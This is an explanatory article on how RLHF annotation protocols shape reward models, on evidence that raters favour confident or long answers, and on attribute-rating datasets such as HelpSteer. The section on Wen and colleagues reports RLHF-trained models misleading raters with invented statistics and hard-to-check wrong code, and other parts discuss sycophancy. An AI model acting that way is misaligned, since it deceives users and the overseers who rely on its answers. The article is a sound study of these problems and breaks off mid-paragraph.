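# Annotation protocols that reduce rater bias toward confident or verbose answers

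## How rater judgments become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of which answers are better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or clarity. Raters compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model, called the policy during this training, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

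In experiments, raters often favour confident or long answers, even when those answers are wrong or no more useful than the alternative. A reward model trained on their judgments learns this bias too. A developer can try to correct the reward model after training or can change the annotation protocol. The protocol includes everything that determines how a rater reaches a judgment, from the choice of rater to the wording of the question.

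### From two answers to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known description of the pipeline, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's own answers. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine ranked answers gave 36 comparisons.

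The result is a set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that records which answer the rater judged better. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" answer is only the one judged better of the two, and both may be wrong.

To get from labels to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden value u and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference:

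P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(u_A − u_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Applied to the difference between two scores, it gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

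The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer. Lambert derives the loss that training tries to make small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order. After training on enough pairs, the gap between two scores estimates the log odds that a rater would prefer the first answer to the second.

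This loss does not measure whether an answer is true. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the reward model as an approximation to human preferences, distinct from the true reward, which nobody observes. Zhao (2026) tells students in *Lecture 20* of a Brandeis University course on annotation that if raters systematically prefer longer answers, the reward model will give those answers higher scores.

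In the last stage, the policy answers a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers with higher scores. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from its starting point. No rater labels these answers, and optimisation can enlarge a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight bias toward longer answers in the preference data. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. This method depends just as much on the labels, and Zhao warns that biases are harder to detect without a reward model to audit.

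### What a protocol fixes

Public knowledge of how companies collect preference data is thin. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers gathered it. Still, the parts that a developer can change are clear enough:

- Who rates. Ouyang and colleagues recruited contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and screened them with a test. Other projects use experts, or a product's own users. It may also matter whether the rater wrote the prompt.
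- What the rater sees: two answers or nine, with or without formatting, alone or next to source material.
- What the rater has to decide. One overall preference is the usual question, but a protocol can ask about correctness and style separately, or supply a written list of criteria.
- The scale. One common design has five points with a tie in the middle; an early Anthropic project used eight points, which forces a choice.
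- The tools and time available, such as a search engine or an automated fact-checker.
- How the ratings become a label: one rater per pair or several, and what happens when they disagree.

These choices are easy to overlook because a rater will produce a label under almost any of them. Zhao has students vote between two explanations of opportunity cost for a high-school student, a longer, formal one and a short one that uses a $15 lunch as its example. Everyone votes, although the class never agreed on criteria. The effect of some choices is also lost before training. Lambert notes that developers generally reduce the graded scale to a plain chosen-or-rejected label, so a rater's "slightly better" and "much better" become the same training example.

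### What goes into a judgment

A simple way to represent a biased rater is to split the perceived value of an answer into parts:

u = q + w_length × length + w_assertiveness × assertiveness

Here q is the quality the rater perceives, which may differ from the answer's actual quality. Assertiveness is how sure the answer sounds, regardless of its accuracy. The two weights measure how much perceived value an answer gains from being longer or more assertive when q stays the same. Length and assertiveness are surface cues, features of presentation that can sway a judgment without changing the answer's substance. Real judgments also depend on other factors. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert lists tone, format, taste, the annotator's culture and even the interface among the things that a reward model compresses into one number.

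Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang made a closely parallel split in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, they added the differences in length and in counts of headings, lists and bold text to a Bradley-Terry regression on the votes. Length was the dominant style factor, and the ranking of models shifted noticeably once they controlled for it. They caution that their analysis is observational and that longer answers may win partly because they are better.

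That caveat is the reason to distinguish length from verbosity. Length is a count of words or characters, while verbosity is length beyond what the prompt calls for. A twelve-step installation guide is long but not verbose if the installation takes twelve steps, and its useful content belongs in q. Only the credit an answer gets for length on top of its content belongs in w_length. Similarly, *One Bias After Another* (2026) aims only for a reward that doesn't change with length when correctness is held fixed, not one that is neutral about length in general.

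Ignoring the distinction can make a reward model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports earlier results on two corrections, one that balanced lengths in the training data and one that gave length its own output in the reward model. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

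### A worked example

Suppose a user asks whether Rome or New York is further north. Answer A is correct but hedged: "I think it's Rome, by about a degree, though the two are close." Answer B is wrong but confident: "New York. Its harsh winters leave no doubt." The answers are about the same length, so only quality and tone matter. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

The rater half-remembers the map and perceives A as 1.0 better in quality, but B's tone adds 1.5 to its perceived value. The difference is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and sigmoid(−0.5) is 0.38. So the rater picks A, the correct answer, 38% of the time, and a reward model that fits this pair exactly will score B 0.5 higher.

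More labels would help if raters' errors were merely random. Random errors pull the better answer's win rate toward 50% but not below it, so with enough labels that answer still comes out ahead. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, without recovering their exact values.

Collecting more labels does not correct a bias that raters share. If each rater picks the correct answer only 38% of the time, its share of wins will typically land within about five percentage points of 38% with 100 labels, and within about half a point with 10,000. Majority voting makes the problem worse, because if five such raters vote independently on each pair, the correct answer wins only 28% of the time.

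Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the case where only some of the labels carry the bias. Their concern is a hypothesis about raters under psychological strain, but the arithmetic is general. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose chance of choosing an answer has shifted by δ, the overall win rate shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are. With a fifth of the labels shifted by 15 percentage points, a 50% win rate becomes 53%, and the fitted reward gap grows by about 0.12. That is small for one pair. It becomes a steady advantage when the same shift recurs across a whole class of prompts. (These figures are also illustrative; nobody has measured f or δ for strained raters.)

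*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves when a reward model learns a related bias from raters, a preference for answers that endorse a user's false belief. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores. It uses the log odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' preferences exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average when this number is positive and correction when it is negative. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative average, because a few very lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. The algebra does not depend on what the two groups of answers are, so the result should also apply to confident and hedged answers. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy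 is a feature of the preference distribution and not a failure of reward modelling, which is a good reason to look at how raters form their preferences.

### Two routes to a better label

In the example, a change of protocol can raise the correct answer's 38% in two ways.

A protocol can make the error easier to see. If the rater has to look at a map before judging, the error in B becomes plain and the perceived quality gap grows from 1.0 to 2.0. B still gains 1.5 from its tone, but the net difference is now +0.5 in favor of the correct answer, which wins 62% of the time. The reward model then ranks the pair correctly. Fact-checking aids, expert raters and longer time limits all work mainly this way.

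The protocol can instead reduce the weight raters give to the surface cue. Suppose the instructions tell raters to disregard tone, or a separate question lets them score style on its own, and B's bonus falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The perceived quality gap is still 1.0, and the correct answer again wins 62% of the time.

The two routes give the same figure here but have different limits. Checking does not reduce the rater's preference for confident prose. Given two equally correct answers, the same map-reading rater still chooses the confident one 82% of the time (sigmoid of 1.5), so the reward model still learns to favor assertiveness. Lowering the weight on confidence is limited by what the rater knows. Because the perceived gap is 1.0, even a rater indifferent to tone would choose the correct answer only 73% of the time, and one who missed the error altogether would be guessing. A protocol that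 made both changes would bring the figure to 82%.

Both routes change the labels, but a third option is to correct the reward model after training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat the score as an underlying reward plus a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias from the average score of answers of similar length, then subtract it. This needs no new data or training. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, by an average of 3.11 points. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects trained reward models, and covers other countable features such as paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks.

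Such corrections are easy to apply and seem worthwhile for length. But they can only remove a cue that someone can measure, and they cannot supply knowledge that the raters never had. If the rater in the example had missed B's error completely, the perceived quality gap would be zero and the correct answer would win 18% of the time. Subtracting the tone bonus exactly would raise that only to 50%. Length and quality can also be correlated. Huang and colleagues assume that the true difference in quality averages zero at every combination of lengths, so where longer answers really are better, their correction also subtracts reward for real quality.

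### Counterfactual pairs

A developer who sees only the 38% cannot tell which route to take, because the same number can result from a quality gap of 1.0 against a tone bonus of 1.5 or from a rater who ignores tone and believes that New York is further north. Ordinary preference pairs do not separate these explanations because their answers differ in many respects at once.

A counterfactual pair separates the effect of a surface cue from the effect of perceived quality. The pair is two versions of one answer that differ in a single surface cue and, as far as possible, nothing else. Perceived quality then cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so the win rate reflects only the cue. If raters choose the confident version over the hedged version 82% of the time, the effect of tone is about 1.5 in log odds.

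Researchers can use the same method on a reward model to check whether a change in the labels has affected it. *DynaCF* (2026) keeps the prompt and the rejected answer fixed and rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise its formatting, verbosity or tone while preserving its content. It then measures how much the chosen answer's score margin over the rejected answer changes, and whether the margin turns negative, meaning the reward model now prefers the rejected answer. *One Bias After Another* uses school mathematics problems, whose solutions a writer can pad or compress without making them wrong. Its padded correct solutions average 477 words.

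Two alternatives don't require rewriting answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses rewritten answers for cues including length and assertiveness, but it also collects 1,000 natural pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long. A reward model that relies on length will get many of these pairs wrong. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses regression to estimate what an automated judge would prefer if both answers were the same length. This raised its correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Neither method isolates a cue as cleanly as a good rewrite, because natural pairs also differ in content and regression can mistake quality for length.

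Changing only an answer's tone is harder than changing only its length, because removing a word like "probably" also changes what the answer claims. Where the evidence is divided, the hedge is part of the correct answer, so a rater who prefers the hedged version is showing good judgment rather than resistance to a confident tone. The cleanest tests of whether raters favor assertiveness therefore use questions with settled answers, where a hedge adds no information about the world.

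## Evidence that raters favour confident and long answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) describes two experiments. The first looked at which errors raters penalise when they give an answer a single overall score. The second tested whether a confident tone hides errors by comparing raters' verdicts with a slower check of the same kind of answers.

### What an overall score leaves out

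Hosking and colleagues began with ten types of error that a rater can mark as present or absent in almost any answer. Three concern accuracy: factual errors, inconsistency with the prompt (such as a summary that changes a figure in the article) and self-contradiction. The other seven are irrelevance, repetition, wrong format or length, refusal of a reasonable request, bad grammar or spelling, harmful content, and claiming abilities a chatbot lacks, such as by offering to make a phone call.

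Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were human-written references. The tasks were to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Crowdworkers saw two answers at a time, and the researchers combined four ratings for each of 900 answers. One group of raters marked errors, and a different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Using separate groups matters because looking for errors changes the overall score. When the error-markers also gave overall scores, their scores were more strongly related to almost every type of error than the other group's were.

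The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors. Each weight is the expected drop in score when an error of that type is present. Refusals lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. Four error types had zero weight, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so the result doesn't show that raters tolerate harmful content.

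A low weight on factual errors could mean that raters don't notice them, or that they notice but don't mind. The regression can't separate the two, because its error labels also came from crowdworkers, who may have missed errors. These crowdworkers agreed with each other less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale) than about refusals (0.94).

To catch inattentive raters, the researchers included some pairs in which one answer was a response the same model had written to a different prompt. For example, a correct recipe for sloe gin might appear under a question about bicycle tyres, where it would be irrelevant but still correct. Raters scored the mismatched answer below its partner more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They also correctly saw no extra repetition or formatting errors in it. But they marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction,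 neither of which depends on the prompt. Their instructions had defined a factual error as one that is wrong whatever the prompt said.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer that influences the rest of their judgments, which is known as the halo effect. If so, a rater who dislikes an answer will find errors that aren't there, and one who likes it may overlook real ones.

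### Errors behind an assertive tone

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer in one of four styles: "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", cautiously and with uncertainty, in simple language as if for a child, or in complex and technical language. They also collected a fifth set of answers with no style instruction, for a total of 1,500 answers. A third group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

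A change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes. The authors therefore checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, as an estimate of the true rate. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out answers that refused the request:

| Hidden instruction | Answers in which raters saw a factual error | Answers in which the authors saw one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
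| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The authors found factual errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but raters reported them less than a third as often in the assertive answers. Raters reported factual errors at 57% of the authors' rate for cautious answers and 9% for assertive ones. Inconsistency with the prompt followed the same pattern. Complex language made no significant difference to how many factual errors raters reported, so the effect seems to come from tone rather than vocabulary.

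The answers are not true counterfactual pairs, because the models wrote each one afresh and the content changed along with the tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. The authors' counts are also small. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five settings, 12.5% is about seven or eight answers and 24.6% is about fifteen. The authors also knew what they were testing, which is why they call their own ratings "not strictly" unbiased. I would not rely on the doubling of true errors. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%, which shows raters missing errors, is too wide for small samples to explain.

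Lack of time helps to explain the misses. The researchers told raters to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but the typical rater spent less than three minutes checking both answers in a pair for seven possible errors each. This estimate follows from the pay, which was 60 pence per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may seem more assertive. The question's wording adds to the doubt because raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and better answers are usually more persuasive. The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers controlled them. Asking for an assertive tone raised the overall score only slightly, while asking for a cautious tone produced the lowest-rated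 answers.

### A penalty for hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a similar asymmetry in existing preference data. They searched four datasets for expressions of certainty ("I'm certain") and uncertainty ("perhaps"), then compared how often each appeared in the answers that raters chose and rejected. Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), although the team had expected raters to favour certainty. Expressions of uncertainty were also more common in rejected answers (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters chose answers that expressed uncertainty 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones that expressed certainty.

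So raters penalised hedging but did not reward emphasis. An experiment in the same paper suggests this is because plain statements already sound confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked them to decide whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on emphatic and plain openings equally often, nearly 90% of the time, but looked the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. An annotation protocol that only warns raters about emphatic answers would therefore miss most of the problem.

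The dataset counts don't control for correctness, and hedged answers may lose because they are more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models with multiple-choice questions, answers with expressions of certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers only 32%. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is correct would do well to pick the confident one. The differences in the counts are also small, and one of the four datasets is synthetic. Hosking and colleagues' comparison with their own error checks is stronger on correctness, because it shows that raters missed real mistakes.

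### Wrong answers that raters approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined how often people approve wrong answers when they have only a few minutes to judge and are paid more for correct judgments. In the reading task, 35 raters recruited on Upwork saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with its supporting argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

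The researchers compared answers from the same model before and after RLHF. The table gives the share of wrong answers that raters approved, on questions that both versions got wrong:

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
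| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, raters' overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Raters tried just as hard with the version after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on the version after RLHF on the programming task.

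These raters were responding to more than tone or length. After RLHF, the model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. The experiment is best read as evidence about raters who can't check an answer in the time they have and judge it by how well supported it looks.

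*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes that paper's account of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues inspected the code for the reading task and found that training cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. They re-ran one of the three settings with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original set-up.

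Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies also shorten inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it. The first argument is weak when shortening makes most of the questions unanswerable. The critique is a good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF produces an effect this large.

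Chandna and colleagues' findings weaken the evidence about raters less, because they didn't repeat the human study and Wen and colleagues' raters did have the passage in front of them. The passage averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Even before RLHF, the raters approved more than four in ten of the wrong answers.

### Longer answers

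The first evidence for a length bias is that the longer answer tends to win in several large preference datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having a language model read each pair of answers and pick the one that showed more of a given trait, such as verbosity or confidence, then comparing the model's picks with the human votes. The resulting measure, called strength, equals the number of comparisons won by the answer with more of the trait, minus the number it lost, divided by the total number of comparisons.

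In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from June to August 2024, the strength for "more verbose" was 0.16, or 16 more wins than losses per 100 comparisons. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and factual correctness 0.11. The language model judged which answer was wordier, not whether the extra words were useful, so "verbose" here is closer to plain length. The ranking of the traits may not reflect how much raters care about each one, because a trait also scores low if few pairs differ in it, and two answers may differ in length far more often than in accuracy.

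Raters' preference for longer answers was stronger in MultiPref, a dataset where two experts and two non-experts judged every pair. The longer answer had about 31 net wins per 100 among experts and 37 among non-experts. But in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that single features, including length, had weak effects on their own.

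Raters may choose longer answers because they are often better. Counting how often longer answers win can't rule this out, because the count doesn't separate the effect of length from the effects of other qualities that come with it.

Li and colleagues' style-controlled regression on Chatbot Arena votes, published in 2024, answers part of it. In simplified form, it is:

log odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + w_length × (difference in length) + formatting terms

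Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the two models. If one model is both better and wordier than its rivals, its strength can account for the wins that come from being better. The length weight, the largest of the style weights, then reflects whether longer answers win more often than the two models' strengths would predict. But a model's answer to a particular prompt may be longer because it contains more substance, and the regression would attribute the effect of that substance to length too.

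In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, so any real advantages of the longer answers were the same for both groups. If non-experts favoured longer answers only for those advantages, experts should have favoured them at least as strongly, assuming experts are better at recognising quality. Instead, the experts' preference was weaker by about six net wins per 100. This suggests that some of the non-experts' preference is bias, but it doesn't measure how much of the experts' own preference is bias.

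Raters also seem to notice obvious padding. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with length up to a point, then fell as answers began to repeat themselves. They also cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this partly to a wordy, chatty style, but people did not prefer ChatGPT's answer in most comparisons.

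None of these designs isolates verbosity, because that would require human votes on pairs of answers that differ only in padding. Although there is strong evidence that raters favour longer answers, the evidence that they favour padding is therefore mostly indirect.

### Whether the effect persists

Hosking, Wen and Zhou's experiments used models that are now several generations old, and current models give more accurate and more polished answers. Two later studies looked for the same preferences in newer or broader collections of votes.

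Findeis and colleagues found that raters still favoured confident answers in the 2024 Arena votes. Answers with more confident statements had 10 net wins per 100 comparisons, and answers that acknowledged their limitations or uncertainty more had 5 net losses. Preferences for confidence and verbosity were similar in PRISM, a dataset of about 8,000 conversations that focuses on controversial and value-laden topics.

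In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained a network to break the difference between two answers into a small number of recurring features, without choosing the features in advance. A language model then described each feature. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in word count. This control removes the possibility that confident answers win only because they are longer.

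The results depend on the setting. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. Some of that penalty may be for deflecting, since the two were measured together. Among Reddit users, definitive, unqualified answers won 8 points more often. But in PRISM, answers that asserted definitive opinions won 8 points less often, and those that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic won 14 points less often. In Community Alignment, a dataset from 2025, the win rate changed by only 1 point when answers depended on the user's circumstances instead of giving one firm recommendation.

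Raters' dislike of hedging varies with the kind of question, so a developer could not measure it once and subtract it. It seems to be strongest where people want practical help and weaker, or even reversed, where the question is one of values. The effect of formatting was more consistent. Structured answers did better across the datasets, and in Arena, headings, lists and bold text were worth 19 points at equal length.

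Both studies are recent, but many of the votes they analyse are older. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and the Arena votes that Findeis and colleagues used are from the summer of 2024. Both analyses are correlational, and neither replaces the check against known errors, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and Findeis and colleagues used a language model to judge which answer was more accurate. The two studies show that the preferences persisted after the models of 2023, but not whether raters still overlook as many errors in an assertive answer.

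## Scoring several attributes of each answer

An overall score doesn't show whether raters favored an answer for its accuracy or its length. One way to find out is to have them score several named qualities separately. A reward model can then learn to score each quality, and the developer can decide how much each one counts.

A well-documented example is a series of open datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, began it partly to keep models from learning raters' length bias. About 200 contractors in the United States scored 37,120 answers on five attributes, each on a five-point scale from 0 to 4:

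- Helpfulness: how well the answer gives users what they wanted. This doubles as the overall quality score.
- Correctness: whether the answer is free of errors and leaves out nothing necessary.
- Coherence: whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition.
- Complexity: how advanced the language is, from words a child could follow to those of an expert.
- Verbosity: how long or wordy the answer is for what the prompt asks.

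The contractors scored each answer on its own. Wang and colleagues preferred this to comparing answers in pairs because the work grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of that number.

Verbosity scores depend on the prompt, so two answers of equal length can get different scores. Under the *HelpSteer2* guidelines (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. The scale does not separate padding from useful detail, since an answer can score 4 either because it repeats itself or because it contains many insights. A high verbosity score therefore suggests padding only when helpfulness is low.

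None of the five attributes covers assertiveness. The closest instruction in the guidelines is to score an answer that declines for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts. Raters can tick a box when they are unsure of their correctness score, but this records their own confidence, not how confident the answer sounds.

### From five scores to one reward

The HelpSteer2 reward model has five outputs, one for each attribute. Training minimises the squared difference between each output and the raters' score:

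loss = average of (predicted score − raters' score)²

If the raters gave an answer 3 for correctness and the model predicts 2.2, the squared error for correctness is 0.64. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a predicted 3 is meant to represent the same level of quality on every prompt.

To rank answers or train a policy, the developer has to combine the five outputs into one number. Wang and colleagues used a weighted sum. For the reward model that they built on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the weights were:

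reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

Because of the minus sign, each extra point of verbosity lowers an answer's combined score by 0.4 if its other scores stay the same. Two answers from the rater guidelines show the effect. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The table combines the guidelines' ratings with the published weights.

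| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6.7 |

The terse answer wins by 0.9. It gains 0.65 from its higher helpfulness score and 0.8 from the verbosity penalty on the other answer, and loses 0.55 because its language is simpler. If the raters had found both answers equally helpful, it would have won by only 0.25.

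The reward for complexity can outweigh the penalty for verbosity. An answer that scores one point higher than another on both attributes gains 0.15 overall, so padding that sounds expert can still raise the overall score.

Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the best results on RewardBench, so the verbosity weight of −0.4 reflects what separates good answers from bad ones in that test, not how biased the raters were. Their larger reward model, with 340 billion parameters, had a similar verbosity weight of −0.33.

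When they trained policies, they dropped complexity and verbosity and kept only the first three terms. With those terms, "No" leads by 7.6 to 6.95, entirely because of its higher helpfulness score. If raters had given both answers a 4 for helpfulness, the answers would have tied. Without the verbosity penalty, any protection against padding had to come from helpfulness ratings that were already free of length bias.

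Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model can distinguish verbosity from quality if it predicts verbosity separately. This is plausible, but a separate verbosity output does not remove the bias from the other outputs. If raters give long answers extra credit for helpfulness, the squared-error loss trains the helpfulness output to overrate those answers too. The paper reports no test of whether the helpfulness output still favoured long answers.

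### What changed between the two datasets

HelpSteer had one rater score each answer, while HelpSteer2 used at least three and added two more if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. HelpSteer2's raters scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a much better score. The team clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as unclear prompts, and the contractor that managed the raters removed people who often disagreed with the rest.

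The researchers measured inter-annotator agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily. For helpfulness, agreement rose from 0.465 in the first batches to 0.706 after these improvements, and to 0.791 once the researchers removed answer pairs on which raters still differed widely. For verbosity, it rose from 0.342 to 0.548. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

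Some of this gain is automatic, because the team kept only the three ratings of each answer that agreed most. In the same group's later comparisons, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), keeping the three closest judgments and dropping the most disputed pairs raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843, although no rater had changed a judgment.

This kind of filtering can also remove the raters who were right. Suppose three people score a confident, wrong answer 4, 4 and 1, and only the third has noticed the error. Because the scores are far apart, two more people rate the answer, and they give it 4 and 1. The filter keeps the three closest scores, which are all 4s, and drops the scores from both raters who caught the error.

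The most encouraging change is that the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced raters less. The verbosity scores were also less spread out in HelpSteer2, which by itself lowers a correlation. But that does not explain the fall, because one extra point of verbosity went with about 0.27 points more helpfulness in HelpSteer and only 0.10 in HelpSteer2.

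The new protocol can't take all the credit, because almost everything else changed too:

- HelpSteer's prompts came from contractors and templates, and many included a long text to summarise or rewrite. More than 95% of HelpSteer2's came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations.
- A single model with 43 billion parameters wrote all the answers in HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 used several generations of models, many of them stronger, and some human writers.
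- The average answer tripled in length, from about 500 characters to 1,500.

The correlation between length and helpfulness scores could have fallen even if raters were as biased as before. When answers are short, longer ones are often more helpful because they supply something that was missing, but extra words add less once most answers are already full. To isolate the protocol's effect, the researchers would have needed raters to score the same answers under both sets of rules.

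Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B as a reward model on each dataset. It scored 66.1 on RewardBench with HelpSteer and 88.8 with HelpSteer2. The largest gains were in safety (56.8 to 92.8) and in mathematics and coding (54.9 to 90.7), while the score for ordinary chat fell from 93.3 to 91.3. Cleaner ratings may well have contributed to the overall gain, but so may better answers and more varied prompts. RewardBench also doesn't measure length bias separately, and the researchers had tuned the attribute weights on it.

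### Five scores or one impression

Attribute ratings can separate accuracy from style only if raters judge the two separately. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.85 in HelpSteer and 0.94 in HelpSteer2, where either score accounts for nearly 90% of the variation in the other.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to nearly all the answers being coherent, so that how helpful they were depended on factual accuracy. The definitions also overlap, since an answer gets full marks for correctness only if it does everything the prompt asked. A third possibility is the halo effect, which Hosking and colleagues suspected in their own raters. Raters may base both scores on a single impression of the answer.

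A rough calculation suggests that a rater's errors on helpfulness and correctness are probably related. Individual raters agreed with each other at about 0.79 on each attribute. If each rater's errors on the two attributes were unrelated, the noise left after averaging three raters would keep the correlation between the two scores below about 0.92, even if the attributes were really the same quality. The observed correlation is higher than that.

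That may not be a halo effect, because a rater who misses a false claim will honestly score the answer too high on both attributes. Either way, if a confident tone hides an error and raises both scores by a point, the reward rises by 1.45 (0.65 + 0.8), and no other attribute lowers it for tone.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, measured the halo effect more directly. Crowdworkers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles, all written by people, from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, each task covered a single criterion, and the researchers released the tasks on different days. In the other, workers rated all five criteria at once.

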